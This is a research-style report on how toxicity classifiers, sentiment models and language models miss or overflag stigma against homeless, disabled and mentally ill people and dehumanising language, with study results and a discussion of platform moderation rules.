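- **Religion:** Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other
- **Race or ethnicity:** Black, white, Asian, Latino, other
- **Disability:** physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other

A comment about a homeless man with schizophrenia could get the psychiatric label, but no label records that he is homeless.

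### What raters and classifiers missed

Kiritchenko and colleagues checked whether the low share of toxic labels simply meant that people discuss poverty politely. They read comments from the Civil Comments test set, which developers keep aside for evaluating models. Of the 11,701 comments labelled toxic, 93 mentioned poor people, and the team judged only 21 of those to be hostile to the poor. They then read 300 random comments that mentioned poor people and that every rater had considered harmless, and found hostility in 54 (18%).

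The team ran three classifiers on these 75 hostile comments and counted a comment as detected if it scored above 0.5. Detoxify was trained on Civil Comments, a second model (Wiki+Civil) on Civil Comments and Wikipedia discussions, and TweetEval on tweets.

| Classifier | Caught, of the 21 with a toxic label | Caught, of the 54 that raters considered harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 12 | 0 |
| Wiki+Civil | 14 | 1 |
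| TweetEval | 18 | 4 |

All three caught at least 83% of toxic comments in the full test set, so they weren't generally poor at finding what raters called toxic. TweetEval caught the most hostile comments, but it also flagged so many non-toxic ones that fewer than a third of its flags on the full set were correct.

The models' poor results in the right-hand column are partly due to how the team chose the comments. No rater had flagged any of the 54, and two of the models were trained on labels from raters working on the same dataset, so a model that imitates those raters well should miss these comments. The results also don't give an overall miss rate for hostility to the poor, because they leave out comments on which the raters disagreed. TweetEval's result is more informative because that model was trained on different labels and still missed 50 of the 54.

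The Civil Comments raters were not necessarily wrong. They were asked about incivility that would make users leave a discussion, while Kiritchenko and colleagues looked for any "explicit or implicit" rejection, aversion or contempt, which even a polite comment can contain. Kiritchenko and colleagues concluded that the existing datasets are unsuitable for training models to find hostility to the poor, and called for new ones, along with written guidelines and training for annotators.

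### Newer datasets

Later research has begun to fill the gap. *What is Behind Homelessness Bias?*, by Karr, Smith and colleagues, describes two follow-up studies. Curto and colleagues (2024) compared how online opinion in different countries treats poverty as a crime, and found strong signs of bias against the poor in the United States. Rex and colleagues (2025) drew up a taxonomy of aporophobia and found that people often cite crime or high welfare spending to argue that the poor don't deserve help.

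Rex and colleagues also let annotators separate "direct" bias, where the writer expresses the prejudice, from "reporting", where the writer describes someone else's. The harmful generalisation label in OATH-Frames doesn't make that distinction.

Karr and colleagues planned to use the same distinction in a dataset of at least 2,000 items about homelessness, with roughly 500 each from X, Reddit, news media and the minutes of local meetings. The minutes would be useful because people who object to a shelter at a council meeting probably choose their words more carefully than they would on X.

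### How a missing category leads to misses

A platform's rules can directly shape its classifier. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) explains that X trains its abuse model on previously detected violations. If no rule covers a stereotype about homeless people, moderators have no reason to record it as a violation, and the next version of the model gets no examples of it. Human review doesn't correct this gap, because the reviewers apply the same rules.

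Civil Comments, by contrast, contains thousands of comments about poor people, but the hostile ones are often labelled harmless. The team found 54 hostile comments among just 300 labelled harmless, compared with 21 among all the comments labelled toxic in the test set. If the training comments follow the same pattern, a model trained on them gets more examples of contempt for the poor labelled harmless than labelled toxic. Adding more comments about homelessness would only reinforce this pattern unless the raters also got new instructions.

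Without an identity label, developers are also unlikely to notice the failure. They can use the existing labels to calculate a separate AUC for comments that mention, say, Muslims or gay people, and see whether the classifier does worse on them. To do the same for homeless people, they would first have to find and label the comments themselves. The failure would barely show in overall accuracy either, because only about 1% of Civil Comments mention poor people. A classifier could misjudge all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

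If a platform's rules allow a stereotype, even a perfect classifier wouldn't get it removed, because the moderator who receives the flag would have no rule to enforce.

Platforms' lists of protected groups explain less about Perspective's low scores, because Perspective's definition of toxicity doesn't depend on which group a comment is about. A group's absence from a platform's list can't by itself make a hostile comment about that group score low.

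### Should platforms protect housing status?

The most urgent reason to add homelessness to moderation rules is violence. People who sleep outside can't lock a door, and strangers have beaten and killed them because they were homeless. Some lawmakers treat these attacks as hate crimes. Spain was the first country to make aporophobia an aggravating factor in sentencing, according to Kiritchenko and colleagues. In the United States, the hate-crime laws of Florida, Maine, Maryland and Washington, DC, include homelessness.

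These laws are an imperfect model for a speech rule. They increase the punishment for acts that are already crimes, such as assault, and don't forbid anyone to insult homeless people. They are therefore a better argument for rules against threats, which the platforms already have, than for a ban on stereotypes.

Platforms already protect some characteristics that can change, which weakens the argument that homelessness shouldn't be protected because, unlike race, it is a situation and often a short one. People can change their religion, immigrants can become citizens, and YouTube protects veterans, who chose or were ordered to join an army. TikTok's 2024 rules defined protected attributes partly as traits people are born with or can't change, but they also included attributes for which being attacked would cause "severe psychological harm", and homelessness could easily qualify. The rules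 also allowed for additions on the advice of local charities, and TikTok had earlier added "tribe" in an update that followed consultation with more than 100 organisations.

Another objection is that the lists are already too long. According to the Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023), Reddit's list is much broader than the one in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019) reports that when the company consulted users on a rule about dehumanising language, respondents found the phrase "identifiable groups" too broad because they wanted to keep using such language about political groups, hate groups and others who aren't marginalised. That is a good reason not to protect every group, but it hardly applies to homeless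 people.

The risk to political debate is harder to answer. Meta bans calls to exclude groups on its list from physical spaces or deny them social services. If Meta added housing status to the list, a resident who called on the council to clear tents from a park or opposed a shelter could break the rule. Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that contempt for the poor weakens support for measures against poverty. A critic could reply that a platform shouldn't remove opinions just because they make a policy less popular. Kiritchenko and colleagues also write that platforms can't simply ban such views, and they favour counter-speech and public awareness.

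Meta's rules on immigrants are a possible compromise. They protect immigrants from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to vermin or wishes for their death, while allowing criticism of immigration policy. Similar rules for homeless people would allow arguments about tents and shelters, but they would also allow most stigmatising posts, since less than 1% of those in the British study by Chauhan and Foster were openly dehumanising.

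Even full protection for housing status might not cover the stereotype about begging. Meta trained its moderators to allow "ALL behavioral statements" about groups, including sweeping generalisations, according to materials obtained by The Intercept (2025). "Most homeless people would rather beg than work" is a statement about behaviour, so moderators following that guidance would leave it up.

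## Do classifiers also miss stigma and dehumanisation aimed at other groups?

Toxicity classifiers also give low scores to much of the stigma aimed at disabled people and people with mental illnesses, even though all five platforms in the table above treat disability as a protected characteristic. The classifiers do better with dehumanising language, at least when the writer openly compares people to vermin or a disease.

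### A benchmark for mental health stigma

For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected American news articles and Reddit posts that mention ADHD, alcoholism, autism, borderline personality disorder, depression or schizophrenia. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students, all specialists in stigma, labelled 470 texts and judged 87 of them stigmatising. In one paraphrased post, the writer doesn't want a woman with a history of alcohol problems anywhere near the family, because she might upset the children.

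The annotators labelled a text as stigmatising if it showed at least one sign of stigma, such as a claim that people with a condition are weak or dangerous, a reaction of fear or disgust, or unfair treatment. Using a diagnosis as a metaphor also counted. Texts that only discussed or criticised stigma didn't count, which avoids one of the problems with the harmful generalisation label in OATH-Frames.

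Even specialists often disagreed about whether a text contained stigma. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on 66% of texts. Their AC1, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when people always agree, was 0.40. In one round, a new annotator found stigma in 67% of texts, while two colleagues found it in 30% and 25% of the same texts. The team settled these disagreements by discussion, but another panel could easily have settled them differently.

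The benchmark also contains more stigma and more borderline cases than an ordinary news feed. About 85% of the initial random sample was free of stigma, so the team used a language model to find texts more likely to contain it, and later added texts on which three models disagreed.

The team then ran four ready-made classifiers on the texts. One labelled hate speech, another general sentiment, and a third sentiment towards the condition named in the text. None of these labels had a statistically significant link with stigma (p = 0.81, 0.28 and 0.31). With 470 texts, the tests could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one. The fourth classifier, an open toxicity model called Unbiased Toxic RoBERTa, separated stigmatising texts from the rest with an AUC of 0.60.

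### What an AUC of 0.60 means in practice

The toxicity model scores a random stigmatising text above a random other text about six times out of ten, where guessing would manage five.

This helps moderators only a little. In the forum from the first section, 200 of the 10,000 posts are stigmatising. If the scores of stigmatising posts and other posts follow bell curves of equal width, moderators would have to read about 3,600 of the highest-scoring posts to catch 100 of the 200. If they read posts at random, they would need to read about 5,000.

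The AUC suggests a weak link between toxicity scores and stigma, although Baes and colleagues also report that the correlation between the two was not significant. With 87 stigmatising texts and 383 others, random guessing would produce an AUC of 0.60 or higher less than 1% of the time. The two results can differ because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a correlation uses their raw values, so a few extreme scores can hide a small difference.

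Some of the 87 texts should get low toxicity scores. In 15, the only stigma is something the writer or someone else experienced. One Reddit user, for example, asks for advice because their stepfather dismisses their ADHD and their mother calls it an excuse. Another 24 involve self-stigma, such as a post by someone who missed an event because they were ashamed of their drinking. A platform would have no good reason to remove either post. The team didn't calculate a separate AUC for the 49 texts in which someone only expresses or enacts stigma, and the toxicity model might do better on those. The AUC of 0.60 is therefore strong evidence against using toxicity scores to measure stigma, but weaker evidence that platforms leave up posts they would want to remove.

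### Language models flagged too much

The team also tested four large language models in May 2026. When asked simply whether a text contained stigma, GPT-5.5 found 75 of the 87 stigmatising texts, or 86%. But it flagged 267 texts in total, so only 28% of its flags were right, compared with 19% if it had flagged texts at random.

The table shows the share of stigmatising texts each model found, followed by the share of its flags that were right.

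| Model | Bare prompt | With a definition and examples | With the annotators' rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66%, 31% | 54%, 35% | 36%, 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34%, 27% | 56%, 27% | 49%, 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74%, 39% | 71%, 33% | 55%, 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86%, 28% | 79%, 33% | 75%, 33% |

The last two columns show the effect of the rules alone. The rules reduced Claude's wrong flags from 86 to 47 but increased the number of stigmatising texts it missed from 40 to 56. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed.

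The rules improved accuracy, but F1, which also takes missed texts into account, fell for three of the four models. Baes and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the rules improved performance, mainly by reducing false positives. Claude with the rules had the highest accuracy of any model, at 78%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 81%.

The prompts may have hurt the models' performance. They quoted a definition under which stigma exists when labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination "occur together", but the annotators needed only one sign of stigma. The prompts' rules listed the separate signs but left out metaphorical uses of a diagnosis. A model that followed its instructions closely could therefore disagree with the annotators.

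Many of the wrongly flagged texts were grim but not stigmatising. For example, some models flagged a Reddit user's question about whether cannabis can lead to schizophrenia. Claude overflagged most for schizophrenia, where the share of texts it flagged as stigmatising was 23 percentage points above the true share, averaged over all the prompts. The models were wrong 51% of the time on the texts the annotators had found hardest, compared with 24% on the easy ones.

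Training a model on another stigma dataset didn't help. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on interviews in which people told a chatbot how they felt about a fictional character with depression. It was 92% accurate on other answers from those interviews. On the news and Reddit texts, only 17% of its flags were right, slightly worse than flagging at random. Baes and colleagues suggest it had learned to treat any evaluative talk about mental illness as stigma.

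### Ableist remarks

Ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, often takes the form of praise or advice. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist. Most of these came from social media posts in which disabled people had objected to such remarks, and others came from earlier research. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate the comments on a ten-point scale, and compared the ratings with scores from three toxicity classifiers and four language models.

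| Rater | Toxicity of the ableist comments | Toxicity of the other comments | Ableism of the ableist comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 3.34 | 1.90 | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.03 | 2.21 | – |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 |
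| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 |

The human raters used a definition of toxicity close to Perspective's own. Disabled people rated the remarks at 7 out of 10, and people without disabilities rated them at 6. This weakens the defence that a low score is correct under Jigsaw's definition. However, the raters also scored each comment for ableism, which may have raised their toxicity ratings.

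For each comment, Phutane and colleagues used the highest of the scores a classifier returned, which favoured the classifiers. They also report that Perspective's "identity attack" score, which should suit these remarks best, was lower than its main toxicity score.

The gap between 3.34 and 7.07 is still hard to interpret, because the people rated how bad a comment was, while Perspective estimates how likely it is to be toxic. But Perspective's scores for the ableist comments averaged 3.34 with a standard deviation of 1.97, so at most 22% of them can have reached 7 out of 10, whatever the shape of the distribution. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would therefore miss at least 78% of these comments.

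Perspective ranks the comments better than that miss rate suggests. If the scores roughly followed bell curves, their averages and spreads would imply an AUC of about 0.74 for Perspective in telling ableist comments from the others, about 0.81 for the other two classifiers, and between 0.91 and 0.96 for the language models. These figures are rough because the real distributions weren't bell-shaped and only 25 comments weren't ableist. Some of those 25 had nothing to do with disability, which made them easy to tell from the ableist ones.

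The AUCs are probably higher than for mental health stigma because 62 of the 175 ableist comments were openly hateful. The other 113 were implicitly biased, and the classifiers and three of the language models gave them lower toxicity scores than disabled people did. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.40, while Gemini gave it 2.60.

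Some of the comments are ableist only because of the person they are addressed to. "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" accuses a person with chronic pain of faking, but without that context it could be about almost anything. People in a survey about ableism would naturally imagine it being said to a disabled person. The toxicity classifiers had only the sentence, so a moderate score is reasonable.

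GPT-4 and Claude scored the ableist comments clearly higher for ableism than for toxicity, while disabled people gave nearly the same score for both. So these models could recognise much of the prejudice when asked about ableism by name. But asking this way also produced false positives. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Claude gave it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people gave it 1.33.

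### Disabled people in India and the United States

Disabled people's ratings are averages across people who may disagree. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) translated 100 of the same comments into casual and formal Hindi and collected ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India.

Indian raters scored the ableist comments slightly higher for ableism on average than US raters did (6.97 versus 6.47), but the two groups objected to different remarks. "It's amazing how positive you are!" scored 5.28 in the United States and 1.63 in India, where raters tended to read it as encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" scored 0.67 in the United States, where raters called it merely rude, and 8.13 in India, where they thought it could make a disabled person fear being a burden.

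The study compared four American language models with four Indian ones and didn't test any toxicity classifiers. The American models rated ableism higher than either group of people did, with Gemini averaging 9.32. In the earlier study, an older version of Gemini had given the lowest ableism scores of the four models, so a finding that a particular model is too lenient may not hold for its next release. Phutane and Vashistha write that the Indian models underrated harm. That holds for toxicity, but two of the four, Nanda and Gajendra, gave ableism ratings very close to those of the Indian raters.

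The American models also gave lower toxicity scores in Hindi. "What is wrong with you?" averaged 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi. Part of that gap may come from the translation, since the Hindi version is closer to the gentler "What is your trouble?" But Indian raters gave similar scores in both languages overall, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### The parts of dehumanisation

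A writer can deny that people are fully human without insulting them. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) drew on psychology to break dehumanisation into components, and found ways to measure four of them:

- **Negative evaluation:** the words around the group are unpleasant, or the verbs imply that the writer dislikes it.
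- **Denial of agency:** the text presents members of the group as unable to act, think or feel for themselves.
- **Moral disgust:** the group's name appears in similar contexts to words like "sin" and "pervert".
- **Vermin metaphors:** the name appears in similar contexts to words like "rat" and "cockroach".

They applied these measures to New York Times coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. The descriptions became more humanising, but "homosexual" came to have much stronger dehumanising associations than "gay". A toxicity classifier would probably miss that difference, since neither word is rude and newspaper editors remove most insults.

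The measures work on large collections of text but perform poorly on single posts. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) adapted them as detectors and tested them on 906 dehumanising posts and 906 others. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The negative evaluation measure did worst at finding dehumanisation. Its published scores imply that it caught only about 26 of the 906 dehumanising posts.

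### Tests on dehumanising posts

Saffari and colleagues also tested four language models, first on the same mixture and then on the 906 dehumanising posts and 906 posts containing other kinds of hate. The second test is harder because a model can't succeed just by detecting hostility. The table gives each model's best accuracy.

| Model | Dehumanising or other posts | Dehumanising or otherwise hateful posts |
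|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 50% |

These figures overstate the models' accuracy, since each is the best of five combinations of prompt and scoring rule, chosen after the results were known. With a bare prompt, Claude was only 54% accurate on the harder test. It reached 78% when the prompt included five examples and the researchers counted as dehumanising only the posts it labelled "blatant". When they also counted those it labelled "subtle", accuracy fell back to 54%, because Claude had given that label to most of the other hateful posts.

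That may be due as much to the benchmark as to Claude. The dataset defines dehumanisation as treating people as less than human, often by calling them leeches, germs or rats, and labels subtler abuse "animosity". A threat to beat someone up isn't dehumanising by that definition, but a post complaining that "illegals" get money while hard-working people get nothing is more debatable. Claude called it dehumanising, while the dataset labels it animosity.

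The errors also varied by group. Claude and Mistral most often mislabelled hateful posts as dehumanising when the posts were about groups such as gay men, Chinese people and trans people. Mistral missed more dehumanisation aimed at refugees and South Asians, while Claude missed more aimed at immigrants and lesbians.

Ordinary abuse detectors can find some dehumanising language. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) compares three detectors. A simple one that looked for keywords and a negative tone found 75% of dehumanising paragraphs, but only 24% of its flags were right. HateBERT, a language model adapted to hateful text, found 53% after training on general abuse, and 48% of its flags were right. After training on dehumanising text, it found 55%, and 65% of its flags were right. Specialised training mainly reduced false positives and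 barely increased the number of dehumanising paragraphs the model found. The labelled set had only about 900 examples, and the team used 90% of them for training, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Perspective's results depend on how openly the writer dehumanises. In *Beyond the Explicit*, Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025) had people label 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit. The labels distinguished comparisons to animals from comparisons to machines, and explicit comparisons from implicit ones, such as describing a group as childish or cold. Perspective did reasonably well on strongly negative animal and disease comparisons, such as a post calling Indians a virus that spreads quickly. It and similar classifiers tended to miss comparisons without hostile words, such as a joke that the writer's dogs must be Republicans because when one barks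 for no reason they all do.

Among 4,000 English posts chosen as possible cases of implicit dehumanisation, raters found it in 2,362 but judged only 2,009 of the 4,000 offensive. So even a detector that perfectly matched the raters' judgements of offensiveness would miss at least 353 of the dehumanising posts, or 15%. It could miss many more, since some of the 2,009 offensive posts were probably not dehumanising.

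The raters' agreement was low, though. For implicit animal-like dehumanisation in English, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Republican joke is also the kind of political mockery that every party's supporters face, so a platform might prefer that its classifier not flag it.

### Immigrants as floods and vermin

Writers can use dehumanising metaphors without noticing. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) studied seven that recur in debates about immigration: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. The stock phrase "wave of immigrants" presents people as a force that a country must hold back, and calling them an "infestation" makes extermination sound like a reasonable response.

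The researchers asked a language model to pick out metaphorical words in a tweet, then added a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembled typical sentences for each metaphor. They tested the method on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by an average of about eight people. With GPT-4 Turbo, the AUC was 0.75 when they counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of its raters had said so, and 0.86 when they required 80%. So the method worked better on metaphors that most people noticed than on the subtle ones that had motivated the work.

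Detecting a dehumanising metaphor also doesn't show what the writer thinks of immigrants. In 400,000 American tweets, both liberals and conservatives used such metaphors, though conservatives used them more. Earlier research had found that even writers who support immigration repeat the water metaphor. A platform that removed every post containing "wave of refugees" would delete posts asking for blankets for refugees as well as posts demanding a border wall.

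### Pity, blame, fear and distance

Remarks whose harm classifiers tend to underrate often sound considerate. Someone who prays that God will take away a stranger's wheelchair means well, but also implies that the stranger's life is a misfortune. "Lose some weight and I bet that pain and weakness will subside" sounds like health advice but blames the person for being ill. A writer who wants to keep a woman with a drinking problem away from the children presents fear as a parent's duty, which makes the call for distance seem natural.

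Each of these remarks is harmful because of what the writer assumes about the other person. The same is true of posts that praise people who became homeless "through no fault of their own". Most of the remarks in these studies use plain words, although some writers disguise hostility in coded language that only insiders recognise. To recognise the stigma, a classifier would have to work out what a remark implies and often whom it is addressed to.

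Openly cruel remarks are easier for both people and classifiers to recognise. Disabled raters in both India and the United States gave more than 9 out of 10 to a comment calling all disabled people defective, but they disagreed about compliments and advice. Many Indian raters read the remark about losing weight as good advice, and one said the writer wasn't trying to demean anyone.

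## Why is negative sentiment a poor sign of hostility towards a group?

A furious defence of homeless people can get the same sentiment score as a furious attack on them, because the score doesn't show whom the writer is pleased or angry with.

An ordinary sentiment score measures only tone, the emotional colouring of the words. It doesn't identify the target, which is the person, group or thing the feeling is about. Nor does it measure stance, which is whether the writer is for or against something, and a writer can take a stance without showing any feeling. Bestvater and Monroe point out in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that researchers who use such scores on political texts often want to know the stance instead. The sentiment comparison in OATH-Frames had the same limitation.

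### Four sentences about homelessness

The sentences and scores in this table are invented. The scores run from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

| Sentence | Tone | Stance on homeless people | Tone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a disgrace that the council left homeless people to freeze last night." | Angry | Supportive | −0.8 |
| "I'm sick of these filthy homeless people ruining my street." | Angry | Hostile | −0.8 |
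| "So happy to see homeless families moving into their lovely new flats!" | Cheerful | Supportive | 0.9 |
| "Great news, the homeless are finally gone and our park is lovely again!" | Cheerful | Hostile | 0.9 |

If a researcher counts every negative sentence as hostile, the rule correctly classifies the sentences about the filthy street and the new flats. But it wrongly flags the complaint about the council and misses the hostile sentence celebrating the empty park. Moving the threshold can't fix these errors, because each hostile sentence has the same sentiment score as a supportive one.

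In real posts, people who attack a group probably use negative language more often than people who defend it, so tone should be some evidence of stance.

### How well does tone predict stance?

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) compares stance with sentiment, using human labels for 4,163 tweets on five topics. At least eight people judged whether each tweet's writer was for or against the topic. In a separate round, at least five people judged the tweet's tone without being told the topic.

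The tweets' sentiment often didn't match their stance. About 63% of the tweets on atheism opposed it and 60% used positive language, so at least 23% did both, probably because many religious writers praised God instead of insulting atheists. At least 9% of the tweets on climate change agreed that it was a real concern but used negative language.

The team then tested how well someone could predict stance from perfect tone labels. For each topic, they chose whichever rule worked better: positive language means "for" and negative means "against", or the reverse. The table gives the average F1 for the "for" and "against" labels, alongside the same score for a simple classifier that the team trained on stance labels.

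| Topic | Always guessing the commonest stance | Perfect tone labels | Trained stance classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Feminist movement | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Tone was useful on three topics, where it did slightly better than the trained classifier. It was barely better than guessing on abortion and worse than guessing on climate change. These results are an upper limit, because a real sentiment model makes mistakes about tone and its user can't choose the rule after seeing the answers. For atheism, the published totals imply that the better rule was the reverse one, which treats positive language as opposition.

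Tone was least useful when the writer's opinion was about someone or something other than the topic, as in the complaint about the council. On those tweets, even perfect tone labels scored 0.30, barely above the 0.29 for guessing.

None of the five topics is a group like homeless people, so the figures may not carry over. The tone of jokes is also hard to label because, as Mohammad and colleagues note, someone who mocks others may be enjoying it. They gave ridicule its own answer option and counted it as negative. A model trained on labels like these might score a joke about looking homeless as negative, while a model whose annotators marked cheerful mockery as positive would not.

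### Targeted sentiment

Targeted sentiment analysis addresses the missing target by predicting the writer's feeling towards a particular person or thing in the text. Aspect-based sentiment analysis is closely related but more detailed, and can separate a writer's opinion of a shelter's staff from their opinion of its noise. If it works, a targeted model gives the complaint about the frozen homeless people a negative score for the council but not for the people.

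The sentence about the park is harder because its cheerful words describe the news and the park. A model has to infer that someone who is delighted by a group's absence dislikes the group. According to *NewsMTSC*, developers have mostly built targeted models for reviews and social media, where writers tend to state their feelings openly. The paper introduces a dataset of political news articles to extend this work to news.

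Even a correct score for sentiment towards a particular person or group can give the wrong idea of the writer's stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that is clearly negative about Hillary Clinton but supports her. A neighbour could likewise write, "I can't stand the men outside the shelter, but they have as much right to be here as I do."

### Stance detection

In stance detection, the researcher names a target and the model predicts whether the writer is for it, against it or neither. The text doesn't have to mention the target. For example, a reader can infer from "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" that the writer opposes Donald Trump. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political researchers, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but against Trump. The sentence about the park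 works the same way, so a good stance model could catch it.

A model's result depends heavily on the target the researcher chooses. If the target is "the new shelter", a model would group a resident who worries about the cost with one who despises the people who would sleep there. It might separate them if the target is "homeless people", although the worried resident's post may not show what they think of homeless people.

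A stance model can also end up measuring tone instead of stance. If most opponents in its training data sound angry, it may learn to treat anger as opposition. Political scientists have begun to test for this, including Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025) in *What you say and how you say it*.

### Why pity and plain statements still escape

"Bless them, the homeless are like lost children and need someone to decide things for them" has a warm tone and expresses warmth towards homeless people, and the writer wants them to get help. Models that measure tone, sentiment towards a target, and stance could all classify this sentence correctly without detecting its condescension.

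"Most homeless people would rather beg than work" expresses no feeling. A tone model or a targeted model could reasonably label it neutral. A stance model might label it "against", but someone can believe the stereotype and still vote for more shelters.

In the mental health benchmark by Baes and colleagues, even targeted sentiment had no significant link with stigma. Eight texts treated people as helpless, childlike or incapable, but none openly expressed pity, so a model that relied on sorrowful words would have had little to detect. Tone also seems to have misled the language models in that study. They often missed a hopeful post about recovery whose writer was ashamed of their drinking. Some also flagged a news article about pupils' outbursts, although it presented the behaviour as a sign of unmet needs.

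A researcher could avoid this problem by measuring agreement with a proposition about the group instead of sentiment towards the group. *Stance Detection* treats a stance as the answer someone would give to a proposition, and that answer need not contain any sentiment. The researcher could ask a model whether the writer would agree that homeless people don't want to work, or that they can't make their own decisions. This could catch both the condescending sentence and the one about begging. But it only works for stereotypes that someone has thought of in advance, and each would need its own proposition.

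### When the name of a group changes the score

In the cases so far, the sentiment model scored the tone correctly and its user misread the score. Sentiment models also make errors of their own when they change a score because of who the sentence mentions.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to a competition for gender and race bias. The systems predicted how positive a tweet was, or how much anger, fear, joy or sadness it expressed, from 0 to 1. The researchers filled 11 sentence templates with words for different people and emotions to make 8,640 sentences. They could then compare the scores for "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence about "my dad", or for sentences with common African American and European American first names.

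More than 75% of the entries consistently gave one gender or race higher scores. Of the 36 that predicted how positive a text was, 29 gave more positive scores to sentences with European American names and four did the opposite. For anger, 28 of 46 entries gave higher scores to sentences with African American names.

Most of the gaps were small, averaging 0.03 or less, although the scores for one pair of sentences that differed only in gender were 0.34 apart. The race gaps were even smaller, but the researchers compared scores averaged over 20 names per group, which could hide larger differences between individual names.

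The bias probably came partly from the extra word lists and pre-trained models that many teams used. A simple baseline trained only on the competition's tweets showed almost no difference by race, and the small differences it did show were in the opposite direction to those of most entries on every measure except joy.

These systems are now outdated, but researchers still use the sentences, as the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports a retest on small language models, all of which gave marginally higher emotion scores to sentences about women. The results for race varied by model. A Mistral model gave higher scores to European American names, while a Phi model gave marginally higher scores to African American names. A Llama model gave African American names higher scores for anger and fear but lower scores for joy and sadness.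 A researcher could therefore reverse a finding about race just by switching models.

### Age and disability

Díaz et al., in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, found significant age bias in many of the 15 sentiment models they tested, and reduced it by changing the training data. Age bias is hard to test for because "old" also describes things other than people. A model trained on complaints about old phones and old jokes may also rate text about old people more negatively. "Homeless" could cause the same problem, because hundreds of the tweets Kim and colleagues collected used it to mock someone's hair or appearance.

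In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), Narayanan Venkit and Wilson wrote 1,126 test sentences and found statistically significant bias in four widely used sentiment tools, including Google Cloud's service and VADER, which relies on a dictionary of scored words. In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson again found significant bias in all four. Statistically significant differences can still be too small to matter to someone using the tools.

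### Ninety-three stigmatised groups

Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023) ran the broadest of these tests in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*. They inserted each of 93 stigmatised conditions from a psychology list into two plain sentences, such as "They are people who have depression," and had four sentiment classifiers label the results. Without a condition added, none of the classifiers had labelled "They are people" or "These are people" as negative.

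For 69 of the 93 stigmatised conditions (74%), more than half of the labels were negative. This was true of only three of the 29 comparison conditions (10%), which included being married and having a college degree. For 27 of the stigmatised conditions, including being unemployed or illiterate, every label was negative.

The 93 stigmatised groups that Mei and colleagues studied include people who are homeless, live in public housing, or are working class or poor. They show the result for homelessness only in an appendix chart and don't discuss it.

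The contrast between 74% and 10% probably exaggerates the bias. The comparison list includes compliments such as "healthy", "wealthy", "beautiful" and "handsome", while many of the stigmatised conditions are misfortunes, such as lung cancer or a stroke. A classifier may label a sentence about cancer patients negative because cancer is bad, which isn't a sign of contempt for the patients. It may label "They are people who are homeless" negative for the same reason, since most sympathetic readers would find the sentence sad. But this doesn't explain why all four classifiers labelled "They are people who have less than a high school education" negative.

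The classifiers' design can't explain the whole gap either. Two of them had only positive and negative labels, so even a plain sentence had to get one or the other. The other two also had a neutral label, but they still labelled sentences about stigmatised conditions negative more often, by 51 and 58 percentage points.

A sentiment classifier that lowers a text's score just for containing the word "homeless" would distort any study that used it to measure hostility. A plain news report on the number of homeless people would look more hostile than the same report on the number of tenants. A city where people discuss homelessness more often could appear more hostile to homeless people.

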